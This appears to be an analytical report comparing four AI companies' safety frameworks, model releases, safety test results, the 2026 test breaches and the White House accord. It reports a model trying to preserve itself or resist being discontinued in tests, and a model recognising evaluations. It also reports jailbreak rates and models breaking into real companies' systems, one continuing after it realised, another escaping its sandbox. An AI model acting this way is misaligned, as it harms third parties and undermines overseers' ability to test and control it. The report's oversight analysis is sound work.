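Stelling and colleagues compared Google's and xAI's frameworks before and after a revision and found that both companies had weakened some of their commitments. Version 2.0 of Google's framework gave a doubling of the rate of AI progress from 2020–2024 as an example of substantial acceleration. Version 3.0 removed the figure and the dates. Google also replaced a promise that it "will" update its safety cases with a statement that it "may" do so if necessary.

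Google's version 2.0 named three internal councils that could review decisions, but version 3.0 mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". This change probably moved Google further from Microsoft and Amazon, which scored 90% and 75% for explaining publicly how they govern the process, compared with Google's 10%. Stelling and colleagues caution that a vaguer text does not prove weaker internal practice. They also found no explanation that would let outsiders tell whether Google had learned something or wanted more freedom.

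Companies have since replaced many of the texts that the researchers used:

| Company | Text used | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Version 3.0, in all three studies | Replaced in April 2026 |
| Meta | First version, in the METR and SaferAI studies | Replaced in April 2026 |
| Microsoft | First version, in the METR and SaferAI studies | Revised in February 2026 |
| Amazon | First version, in the METR and SaferAI studies | Apparently still current |
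| Anthropic | Version 2.2, in the METR and SaferAI studies; mainly 3.2 in the thresholds study | Version 3.0 replaced 2.2 in February 2026; 3.4 has since followed |

Google replaced version 3.0 of its framework three months before Anterola and colleagues published their paper. Their example of automated research still holds, because the current version keeps the phrase about historical rates. Some of SaferAI's findings are more outdated. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a measurable standard for its deployment safeguards, but Meta's new framework gives example refusal rates. The paper also criticised Google for having only one threshold level for most dangers, and Google has since added a lower one. Anthropic's version 3.0 removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, so the combined best score may have changed.

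A direct test of convergence would score the first and current frameworks of all four companies on the same criteria, then compare the gaps on each criterion. SaferAI's method would suit this well because SaferAI has published its reasons for all 780 scores. Its 2024 ratings could not serve as the starting point because they also counted research papers and reports on individual models.

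## Which models the companies released, withheld or opened

A company's framework score measures what it has promised, while its release record shows what it did with its models, including who could use them, whether it published the weights and what its safety tests found. Meta's record has changed the most since 2025. It used to publish the weights of its strongest models but now keeps them closed, as Google does.

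### From Llama to Muse

Meta released Llama 4 as an open-weight model in April 2025. It was widely acknowledged to be a disappointment, according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta then reorganised its AI research. That June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as its first chief AI officer and head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

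Meta launched the unit's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but did not release its weights. People could use the model through the Meta AI assistant, and a few partners got a private preview of an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model. Kahn pointed out that this limited access made Muse Spark even more closed than competitors' models, which anyone could pay to use. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

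Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July with a paid API for developers, the first time Meta had sold access to its models, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model. In October it released two closed models, which it called its most capable in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026). Developers can use Muse Wonder through the API, but the stronger Muse Wonder Full has no public API and is available only to subscribers to Meta's coding service, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*.

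On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Meta still opens large models, but no longer its best ones. Wang told Bloomberg that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

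### What the Muse safety tests found

In April 2026 Meta promised to publish reports explaining its test results, its reasons for releasing a model and the limitations it was still working on. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the model's release. The report on version 1.1 is dated the day that version was released.

#### Biological and chemical weapons

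Meta tested Muse Spark's scientific knowledge and its ability to troubleshoot laboratory work and do scientific tasks with software tools. It also tested the model on "bottlenecks", the steps that would normally stop or limit an attacker. The model did well enough that Meta could not rule out that it would contribute materially to a catastrophe, so Meta rated it "high" before safeguards.

On the three sets of bottleneck tests, Muse Spark scored 67 for chemical threats, 50 for biological threats and 92 for carrying out an operation. The best of three unnamed open models scored 53, 56 and 92. A model that anyone could already download therefore did at least as well as Muse Spark on two of the three sets.

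Meta could have argued that Muse Spark did not meet the "uniquely enable" test in its first framework. It published a revised test the day before it released the model, and the change may therefore have led to a stricter rating.

Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor for suspicious behaviour over time. In one test, the deployed system refused 98% of requests that might help someone develop a biological weapon, compared with 95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model.

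#### Cyberattacks

In April, Muse Spark solved 65% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark on the first attempt, compared with the 93% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk "moderate or lower", mainly because the model was too weak to automate the attacks the framework describes.

Version 1.1 solved 93% three months later. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the company could no longer rule out a "high" rating for cyber risk before safeguards, and the model remained "high" for biological and chemical weapons. It still did badly on harder tests, succeeding 0.5% of the time on one set of realistic attack scenarios, compared with 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta added safeguards and released the model only after judging the remaining risk "moderate or lower" in every area, although it could have used those weak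 results to argue for a lower rating.

The safeguards had to cover more situations than before, because developers using the API can write their own instructions and connect the model to other tools. In one test of cyber misuse, attackers succeeded in 3% of attempts against Muse Spark 1.1, compared with 32% to 43% against three competitors' models. But Muse Spark 1.1 refused 5.7% of harmless requests in the accompanying test, more than any of the other three.

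#### Loss of control

The original Muse Spark scored 47.7% on the test of misaligned behaviour for which Meta's example limit is 50%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta acknowledged that its model sometimes tried to preserve itself or resist being discontinued in controlled tests, but considered this acceptable. Version 1.1 scored 1.1% on the same test, an improvement that the example limit didn't require.

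Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model Apollo had previously observed. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use. Meta followed up and found that this recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Meta conceded that behavioural tests alone could not rule out that a model was sophisticated enough to make all its results look credible.

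Meta used evaluations from Google DeepMind to measure stealth and situational awareness. Muse Spark 1.1 passed two of the four stealth challenges, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed three. Using the same tests is a modest form of convergence, because it lets outsiders compare the two companies' models even though the companies set different thresholds.

Comparing one Meta report with the next is harder. In April, Meta reported that attackers could get past the original Muse Spark's refusals 44.6% of the time on a test called StrongREJECT v2. In July, it reported 25.2% for the same model, so the test conditions had probably changed. The amount of testing also varies, since Meta ran only a selection of the original evaluations on a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer.

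Meta could not rule out "high" risk for biological and chemical weapons from Muse Wonder before adding safeguards, but judged the risk "moderate or lower" afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). Meta published these findings in a model card, which summarizes a model's abilities and limits, and said at launch that a full report would be available soon. It therefore released its strongest models with less public evidence than it had published for Muse Spark 1.1. Meta said it had followed its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", while the framework it applied to earlier Muse models had a different name.

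### What Meta reported about its open models

Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters and can run on a powerful home computer. Meta made it by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark. Its licence allows people to modify it and use it commercially.

Meta says Glimmer falls outside its framework's definition of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The company assessed it anyway, and the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, gives it a "moderate or lower" rating in all three areas. Meta tested Glimmer directly only for biological and chemical risks. It inferred the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from those of the original Muse Spark, which was more capable and had received the same ratings.

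The inference is reasonable as far as it is based on the model's abilities. But Meta had assessed Muse Spark as a closed model, and the extra protections against cyber misuse included monitoring, which Meta cannot do when the model runs on someone else's computer.

Meta compared Glimmer's biological and chemical risks with those of other open models, including the larger Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table also includes Muse Spark 1.1's scores on the same tests, from Meta's July report.

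| Test | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3% | 61.9% | 59.6% |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 86.5% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP-Chem) | 75.2% | 87.0% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
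| **Average** | **62%** | **72%** | **70%** |

Glimmer scored lower than Kimi K3 on every test. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats, which is an argument about marginal risk. Glimmer also got a "moderate or lower" rating on the bottleneck tests.

The model card does not report any test of what happens if someone retrains Glimmer to be dangerous. OpenAI ran such a test before it published its gpt-oss models in 2025, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. They write that removing an open model's safeguards takes little money or expertise, and that people have already shared thousands of models with the safeguards removed. The missing test matters less for a weak model like Glimmer than for a strong one, because removing Glimmer's refusals would not give it knowledge it never had.

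Muse Spark Open is a much harder case because Meta had rated both the original Muse Spark and version 1.1 "high" for biological and chemical weapons risk before safeguards, and some of those safeguards work only on Meta's servers. Meta said it gave the open version extra safety training because people can modify it, and that the model met release criteria based on the company's framework, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026).

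If the extra training only taught the model to refuse more often, people could probably undo it. Developers can also use training to try to remove dangerous knowledge, but Özcan and colleagues report criticism that such methods either weaken useful abilities or can be bypassed. Meta could also have argued that the marginal risk was low. Muse Spark 1.1 scored on average less than two points above Kimi K3, so an open model of similar ability would add little to what was already available, at least on these tests. It is unclear how much Meta relied on either argument. A pass under its release criteria is therefore weaker evidence than a published test of what the model can do after an attacker has retrained it.

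### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google kept its Gemini models closed but published the weights of a smaller line called Gemma. When it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Mowshowitz noted that Google's tests of Argon were also inconclusive. Meta and Google have therefore both released a leading model without settling how dangerous it was, and both kept control of the weights.

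Their small open models are also similar. In Meta's comparison, Google's Gemma 4 31B outscored Muse Glimmer on four of the six biology and chemistry tests, averaging 65% to Glimmer's 62%.

Microsoft has published the weights of its small Phi models. There is no confirmation that it has published the weights of MAI-Thinking-1, its flagship reasoning model of June 2026, or a separate safety report for it. Suleyman promised that businesses could adapt Microsoft's models, but customers can do that on Microsoft's servers without downloading the weights. MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore poor evidence for or against convergence.

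Amazon sells access to its Nova models through its cloud service and has not published their weights. It judged Nova Premier safe to release in 2025 after running automated benchmarks, having experts try to draw out dangerous help, and conducting uplift studies. It later evaluated Nova 2.0 Lite under the same framework and released it too.

Amazon's conclusion about Nova Premier is hard to compare with Meta's ratings because Amazon's threshold for weapons is much harder to reach. If Amazon had released Muse Spark 1.1, it might have reported that the model was below the threshold and needed no special safeguards.

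| Company | Most capable model | Form of access | Largest open-weight model | Published safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | Closed; subscribers to Muse Code | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Model card; full report promised at launch |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Closed; restricted at first | Apparently Gemma 4 31B, 31 billion parameters | Yes, October 2026 |
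| Microsoft | Apparently MAI-Thinking-1 | Public weights unconfirmed | Small Phi models; no MAI weights confirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Amazon | Probably Ergo, introduced in December 2026 | Public weights unconfirmed | None in the Nova line | For Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite; unconfirmed for Ergo |

### A shared practice with a large difference

Meta and Google now both keep their strongest models closed and open weaker ones. Their strongest models are about equally capable, so the comparison is fair. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder Full 56 points on its general index and Gemini 4 Argon 53, according to The Free Press Journal. Google was already doing this before 2025, so Meta moved towards Google's practice. Microsoft may also follow this practice, depending on the status of MAI-Thinking-1. Amazon has kept the whole Nova line closed, including its weaker models.

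Meta releases much larger open models than Google does. In April 2025 Meta's largest Llama 4 release had 400 billion parameters and Google's largest Gemma model had 27 billion, a ratio of about 15 to one. The ratio has grown to about 26 to one with Meta's Muse Spark Open and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Parameter count is a rough guide to ability, especially since Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its parameters at a time.

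Muse Spark also performed at about the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro on many of Meta's tests. Google kept Gemini 3.1 Pro closed, whereas Meta published a version of Muse Spark six months after launching it. The companies therefore agree about their very best models, but Meta is still much more willing to give up control of the models just behind them.

### Why Meta closed its strongest models

Many observers think Meta closed its models to make money. The Decoder noted that the company's AI spending must eventually pay for itself. Meta has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure, and in May 2026 it cut about 8,000 jobs, partly to offset that spending, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*.

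Meta's earlier reasoning supports this view. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that giving a model away cost Meta little because selling access was not its business. Meta now sells access to Muse Wonder, charging developers $4 for every million tokens, or word fragments, they send to the model and $20 for every million it produces. Subscriptions cost up to $200 a month. If Meta published Muse Wonder's weights, other companies could sell access to the same model for less. Several already host Muse Spark Open.

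The timing only partly fits this explanation. Meta did not sell general access to Muse Spark until three months after its release, and even then Zuckerberg emphasised providing models "at very low cost", Fortune (2026) reported. Meta may have wanted to keep the option of charging later, or to stop competitors from using its expensive model. But Zuckerberg has defended distillation by saying that people should be able to learn from anything they can observe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. Fear of imitation is therefore less likely to be the main reason, although Meta may also benefit from learning from competitors' models.

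The safety explanation for Meta closing its models has better support than critics sometimes allow. In testing, Meta found a serious danger before it applied safeguards, and some of the safeguards it chose would not work on downloaded weights. However, those tests cannot be why Meta first considered closing its models. Zuckerberg had already warned in July 2025, about nine months before Muse Spark came out, that Meta would need to be careful about open-sourcing.

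Under either explanation, Meta would close its strongest model and open weaker ones, because the strongest model is usually both the most dangerous and the most valuable. To tell the two explanations apart, outsiders would need to see what Meta does with a model that is safe but profitable, or with one that is dangerous but no longer worth much.

Muse Spark Open comes closest to the second case. In August Meta promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, Axios reported. In September it would not say whether it would open version 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It published Muse Spark Open in October, just after Muse Wonder had become its best product. Meta then had less to lose by opening the older model, but Muse Wonder's arrival had not made that model safer. The timing therefore slightly favours the commercial explanation.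 However, Meta could also have spent the wait of more than nine weeks on safety work, and the availability of Kimi K3 could have changed its view of the marginal risk.

Meta has commercial and political reasons for opening models too. TechCentral.ie reported that Wang wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that open models matter for security, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even fully open ones. Meta has less legal incentive to open its strongest models, because the EU's exemptions for open-source AI do not cover models that pose systemic risk.

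Release records also leave out most decisions not to release a model. If a company tested ten models and blocked four, the public might see six reports, each concluding that the risk was acceptable. A company that blocked none would publish ten reports with the same conclusion. Meta's published Muse assessments all concern models it went on to release, so they cannot show how often Meta overruled a commercial plan for safety reasons. Its 2026 decision to delay a Muse model, citing safety and security, is a rare visible exception.

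## How the companies responded to the test breaches and slowdown calls of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during safety tests. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

### Breaches during safety tests

Meta and Google used Irregular, an independent company, to test how well their models could hack. The models were supposed to attack only targets that belonged to the test, but a fault in Irregular's test environment gave them access to the open internet. Meta's Muse Spark entered the systems of one real company, and Google's Gemini entered the systems of three.

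| | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Public confirmation | 5 August | 18 September |
| Time since Irregular told developers | About a week | About seven weeks |
| Outlet that broke the story | The Information | The Wall Street Journal |
| Explanation | Irregular's configuration error | Gemini took the real sites for part of the test |
| Response | An investigation and a promised "full retrospective" | Warnings to the three companies; changes to Irregular's testing |

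Both companies confirmed the breaches on the day a news outlet reported them, so neither deserves much credit for openness. Anthropic disclosed its breaches the week before Meta did.

Google had decided that it did not need to announce the breaches. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the company reasoned that its safety checks had worked, because Gemini stopped in each case before doing further damage. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, carried on after realising that it had reached real companies. Stopping limited the harm Gemini did, but it did not prevent the breaches, because Gemini had already entered three systems.

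Google learned of the May breaches only at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The company apparently heard about them from Irregular rather than detecting them through its own monitoring.

#### Whose fault was it?

Meta blamed its model's breach on "a misconfiguration by Irregular", as Gold (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Irregular replied that it was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that no model had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running software safely. By contrast, one of OpenAI's agents found its own way onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

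Irregular's distinction is fair, because a model that uses an open connection has shown less ability than one that breaks out. But a faulty environment explains only how the models reached the internet, not why they went on to attack companies outside the test. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reported that one of Gemini's targets was a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, which makes that mistake easier to understand.

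Google drew a lesson about the model as well as the environment. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the events showed the importance of training powerful models to act responsibly. This fits Google DeepMind's plan for two layers of protection, a model that behaves well and limits that still hold if it doesn't. Both layers failed in May, the limits completely and the model's judgement partly.

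Meta's public explanation covered only the limits. The retrospective it promised would be better evidence of what the company learned about its model. The Information reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other company's internal environment.

#### Microsoft and Amazon

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears to have reported a similar breach. The Business Times names only OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as affected. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes the company's new controls for AI agents and mentions no breach at Microsoft.

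Microsoft and Amazon have had no publicly known breaches, but this is weak evidence that their models are safer. They may not have used Irregular, or may have tested weaker models. Google had no publicly known breach either until the Wall Street Journal published its story.

The known cases aren't enough to rank the companies. Meta's breach and Google's three all came from the same fault at the same contractor, so they are closer to one observation than to four. They show that a current model can attack a real company without anyone intending it, but they are little help in estimating how often this happens. That depends on the number of test runs, since four breaches in 100 runs would be much more alarming than four in 100,000. The companies and Irregular are also the main sources for what the models did, including the claim that Gemini stopped by itself.

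### The call to slow down

Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He asked the leading developers to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. He also wanted democratic governments to help the companies coordinate and to seek cooperation from authoritarian governments. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to the evaluator proposal.

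| Company | Response to a coordinated slowdown | Who should set the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Hassabis supported the direction | A standards body, probably funded by the industry, would run tests |
| Microsoft | Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" | Many countries, companies and fields, including academia |
| Meta | Zuckerberg opposed it | Each company |
| Amazon | Did not endorse it | The industry in partnership with government |

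#### Google and Microsoft

Demis Hassabis, chairman and co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the details needed work but "the direction is correct". Earlier in the year he had proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. The proposed body would develop tests in areas that matter for national security.

Hassabis gave his support at least two days before the public learned about Gemini's breaches, which Google had known about for about seven weeks. An evaluator with an employee's access might have found out in July. Whether the public would have found out then too depends on the evaluator's freedom to publish without the company's permission. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained a promise not to interfere with such reports.

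Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote on 13 September that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and stays under human control. He welcomed deliberate pacing and the idea of embedded evaluators. NDTV's *'Not Worth Pursuing If...': Satya Nadella Joins AI Slowdown Debate* noted that he was not calling for a halt. Welcoming evaluators also does not commit Microsoft to admitting them. Unlike Suleyman's pledge to stop, Nadella's statement does not place the burden of proof on the company.

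Nadella also objected to letting "a handful of entities" control the process. According to The Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*, he wanted open and closed models to coexist, and businesses to own the models and weights that contain their private knowledge. This position brings him closer to Zuckerberg on the danger of concentrated power, though it also suits Microsoft's business.

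Suleyman went further towards coordination, telling Herrera in *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) that it was time for the top labs to work together on safety, which would mean sharing with third parties how capable their models were. In a later interview, he defended regulation as a normal step for any technology that people need to trust, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*.

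#### Meta

Zuckerberg answered on 15 September that every lab already had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and could do so on its own. He said companies also faced significant legal liability if their models caused harm. Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and Zuckerberg cited the delay in arguing that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

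The delay shows that Meta will sometimes put safety ahead of speed, which a statement of principle could not show. It is weaker evidence that voluntary restraint is enough. If Zuckerberg is right that companies fall behind when they hold back on self-improving AI, a company acting alone can recover from a short delay, but a long one could cause it to lose its place among the leaders. Companies would therefore most need to coordinate on a safety problem that takes years to solve.

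Liability has a similar limit. It gives a company a reason to prevent harms that a court could trace to it and that it could afford to pay for, but a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company would cost society far more than the company could pay.

Meta's critics connected its position to the breach. Zuckerberg published the August letter five days after Meta confirmed that its model had hacked another company. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asking what made Meta think that anyone could control something far more capable. A configuration error doesn't prove that Meta couldn't control such a system, but it shows that Meta's arrangements failed at an easier task.

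#### Amazon

Amazon did not comment until late on 16 September, when a spokesperson answered a question from Reuters. The Straits Times' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards* quoted the spokesperson as saying, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety." Amazon said companies should release models only when the models are ready and safe, and that there were risks if companies did not do this collectively. It did not say whether it would join the other companies' safety measures.

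Like Amazon's framework, the statement covers release and does not restrict development. Amazon also has a large stake in how fast other companies develop AI. It supplies computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI and planned to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Huxiu. A long slowdown could leave it with data centres that earn less than it expected, but a short one might hardly affect sales because, according to Jassy, Amazon had sold all its computing capacity for 2026 and most of it for 2027.

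All four companies stayed close to what they had said before. After the breaches and the public alarm that followed, Meta still did not support a coordinated slowdown, and Amazon still made no promise about development.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out its four layers of control:

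- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
- An independent committee of the board receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

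The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord says turning these steps into law may eventually make sense, but for now nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The original text set no penalties or timetable.

Zuckerberg was reportedly the accord's main author. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Semafor and Politico that he circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. The accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is very close to what Zuckerberg had written two weeks earlier. The role of the accord's board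 committee also resembles the one he gave Meta's independent directors in August, although the committee oversees controls and need not approve releases.

Amodei also signed, and the accord's outside auditor is a weaker version of the embedded evaluators he had asked for. But the four layers do not limit the pace of development, set a capability threshold or include a rule for stopping. Google and Meta could both sign because the accord did not address the question that had divided Hassabis and Zuckerberg.

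#### Who signed, and what followed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google and Zuckerberg for Meta. The other signatories were Amodei, Huang, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed.

The missing signatures don't show that the two companies reject the accord's terms. Microsoft, which did not sign, was well ahead of Meta on internal audit in SaferAI's study, so the accord could make Meta more like Microsoft.

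Fewer of the four companies have joined each successive joint commitment. All four made the Seoul commitments in 2024, three signed the EU Code in 2025, and two signed the accord in 2026. Only Google signed all three. The documents differ in legal weight, and Meta refused to sign the one tied to a binding law but apparently drafted the one with no penalties.

Microsoft and Amazon had apparently still not joined by December. When officials met the signatories on 3 December, the White House listed Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which was apparently there for Musk's xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have their board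 committees meet by the same date.

These dates make the accord easier to check, because an outsider can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. Learning what the auditor found would be much harder unless the companies also agree to publish the findings. The federal Super Intelligence Force was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

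### Does every developer now need containment?

Responsible scaling depends on containment. To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks, a company has to let it attack something. The test is most informative when it resembles the real world, and a person familiar with Meta's breach told Gold that some tests allow limited internet access for this reason. But realism also increases the damage if the limits fail. Companies that want reliable tests of dangerous models therefore have to be able to contain them, whatever their views on openness or superintelligence.

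The companies have acted as if they accept this. Google worked with Irregular on changes to its tests, and Irregular promised a paper on best practices for containment. The text Zuckerberg reportedly drafted commits signatories to keeping models out of systems they should not enter. Microsoft now gives agents their own identities, restricts their tools, and offers software that can intervene while an agent is working. Amazon's Garman wants limits enforced from outside the model. The four companies largely agree on containment in this narrow sense.

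Suleyman asks for a much broader kind of containment, which also depends on what developers teach a model about itself. He told CNBC that an AI system that believed it had rights would be much harder to interrupt or turn off. The breaches came from a human error, not from a superintelligent system outwitting its makers. They show that containment can fail for mundane reasons long before models reach superintelligence, but not whether the kind Suleyman wants is possible.

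Meta's release of open-weight models also conflicts with the need for containment after testing ends. Ten weeks after confirming the breach, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which belongs to the same family as the model that had hacked another company. Each person who downloads it decides what their copy may connect to. According to The Straits Times, the Trump administration had told developers in August that its planned voluntary testing scheme would not cover open-weight models. Containing those copies is therefore left mostly to the people who run them.

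## Competing explanations of the similarities

The safety frameworks of Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon have similar structures, and all four companies now accept that they need to contain models during tests. How long these similarities last depends on what caused them. A company may drop a rule it adopted to satisfy a regulator once the law changes, but it has more reason to keep a rule based on its own test results.

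### Law, imitation and professional norms

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field grow alike, even when this does not make them work better. The first is pressure from governments and other organisations with power over them, as when a factory installs pollution controls because the law requires it. The second is uncertainty, since managers who cannot tell which methods work tend to copy an organisation that seems successful. The third is that professionals who trained in the same places and move between the same employers spread a shared idea of good practice.

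AI companies are open to all these influences. They face many of the same regulators, cannot yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is, and hire from the same small pool of specialists. Holden Karnofsky, for example, worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling in 2023. He later led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund.

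John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued more sceptically in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the structures outsiders consider proper because this brings support and protects them from criticism. If the structure would interfere with the work, the organisation keeps the two apart, which sociologists call decoupling, and discourages close inspection. An AI company could publish a capability threshold, appoint a committee to watch it, and release the same models it would have released anyway.

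### Competition and common learning

Two other explanations do not depend on outside approval. One is competition, in which each company weakens its commitments to match the weakest among its rivals, because a stricter company loses time and customers. The other is common learning, in which companies arrive at similar rules because they build similar models and find similar dangers.

Suppose three companies promise to hold back an unsafe model for up to nine, six and two months. If competition drives their decisions, the two stricter companies cut their promises to two months. If all three instead learn that good safeguards take four months to build, the stricter companies shorten their promises to four months and the weakest lengthens its promise to match. The promises converge in both cases, but the weakest company changes its promise only in the second.

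Competition can also push standards up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits do this. He still considers a commercial race to the bottom "very real".

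| Explanation | Expected order of events | What becomes alike | Does conduct follow the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal pressure | Companies revise their texts around official deadlines | Whatever the law names | Yes, where regulators can check |
| Imitation | A prominent company moves first and others follow | Structure and wording, including mistakes | Only if companies copy the practice too |
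| Professional norms | Changes follow shared guidance and staff moves | Vocabulary and testing methods | Often, because staff believe in the methods |
| Decoupling | Texts change when outsiders' expectations change | The parts outsiders can see | No |
| Competition | The strictest companies weaken first | Expensive promises, at the weakest level | Yes, because the promises ask for little |
| Common learning | Changes follow test results and incidents | Rules for dangers that companies have measured | Yes, sometimes before the text changes |

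### Checking the predictions against the dates

Anthropic and Google published their frameworks before any law required one, so legal requirements cannot explain how the frameworks began. Anthropic says its policy encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to adopt similar ones, and the wording of Google's announcement supports this claim.

Influence may also have run from Google to Anthropic. Google named machine-learning research as a danger in May 2024. In October of that year, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

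Common learning poorly explains why all four companies published frameworks in February 2025. Companies with different models were unlikely to learn the same lesson in the same month, and the deadline they had accepted in Seoul easily explains the timing. That deadline was voluntary, but it came from an agreement with governments, so it was a mild form of official pressure. Amazon's framework also had a threshold for fully automating AI research, which no model could do at the time, so Amazon cannot have been responding to a model that had reached it.

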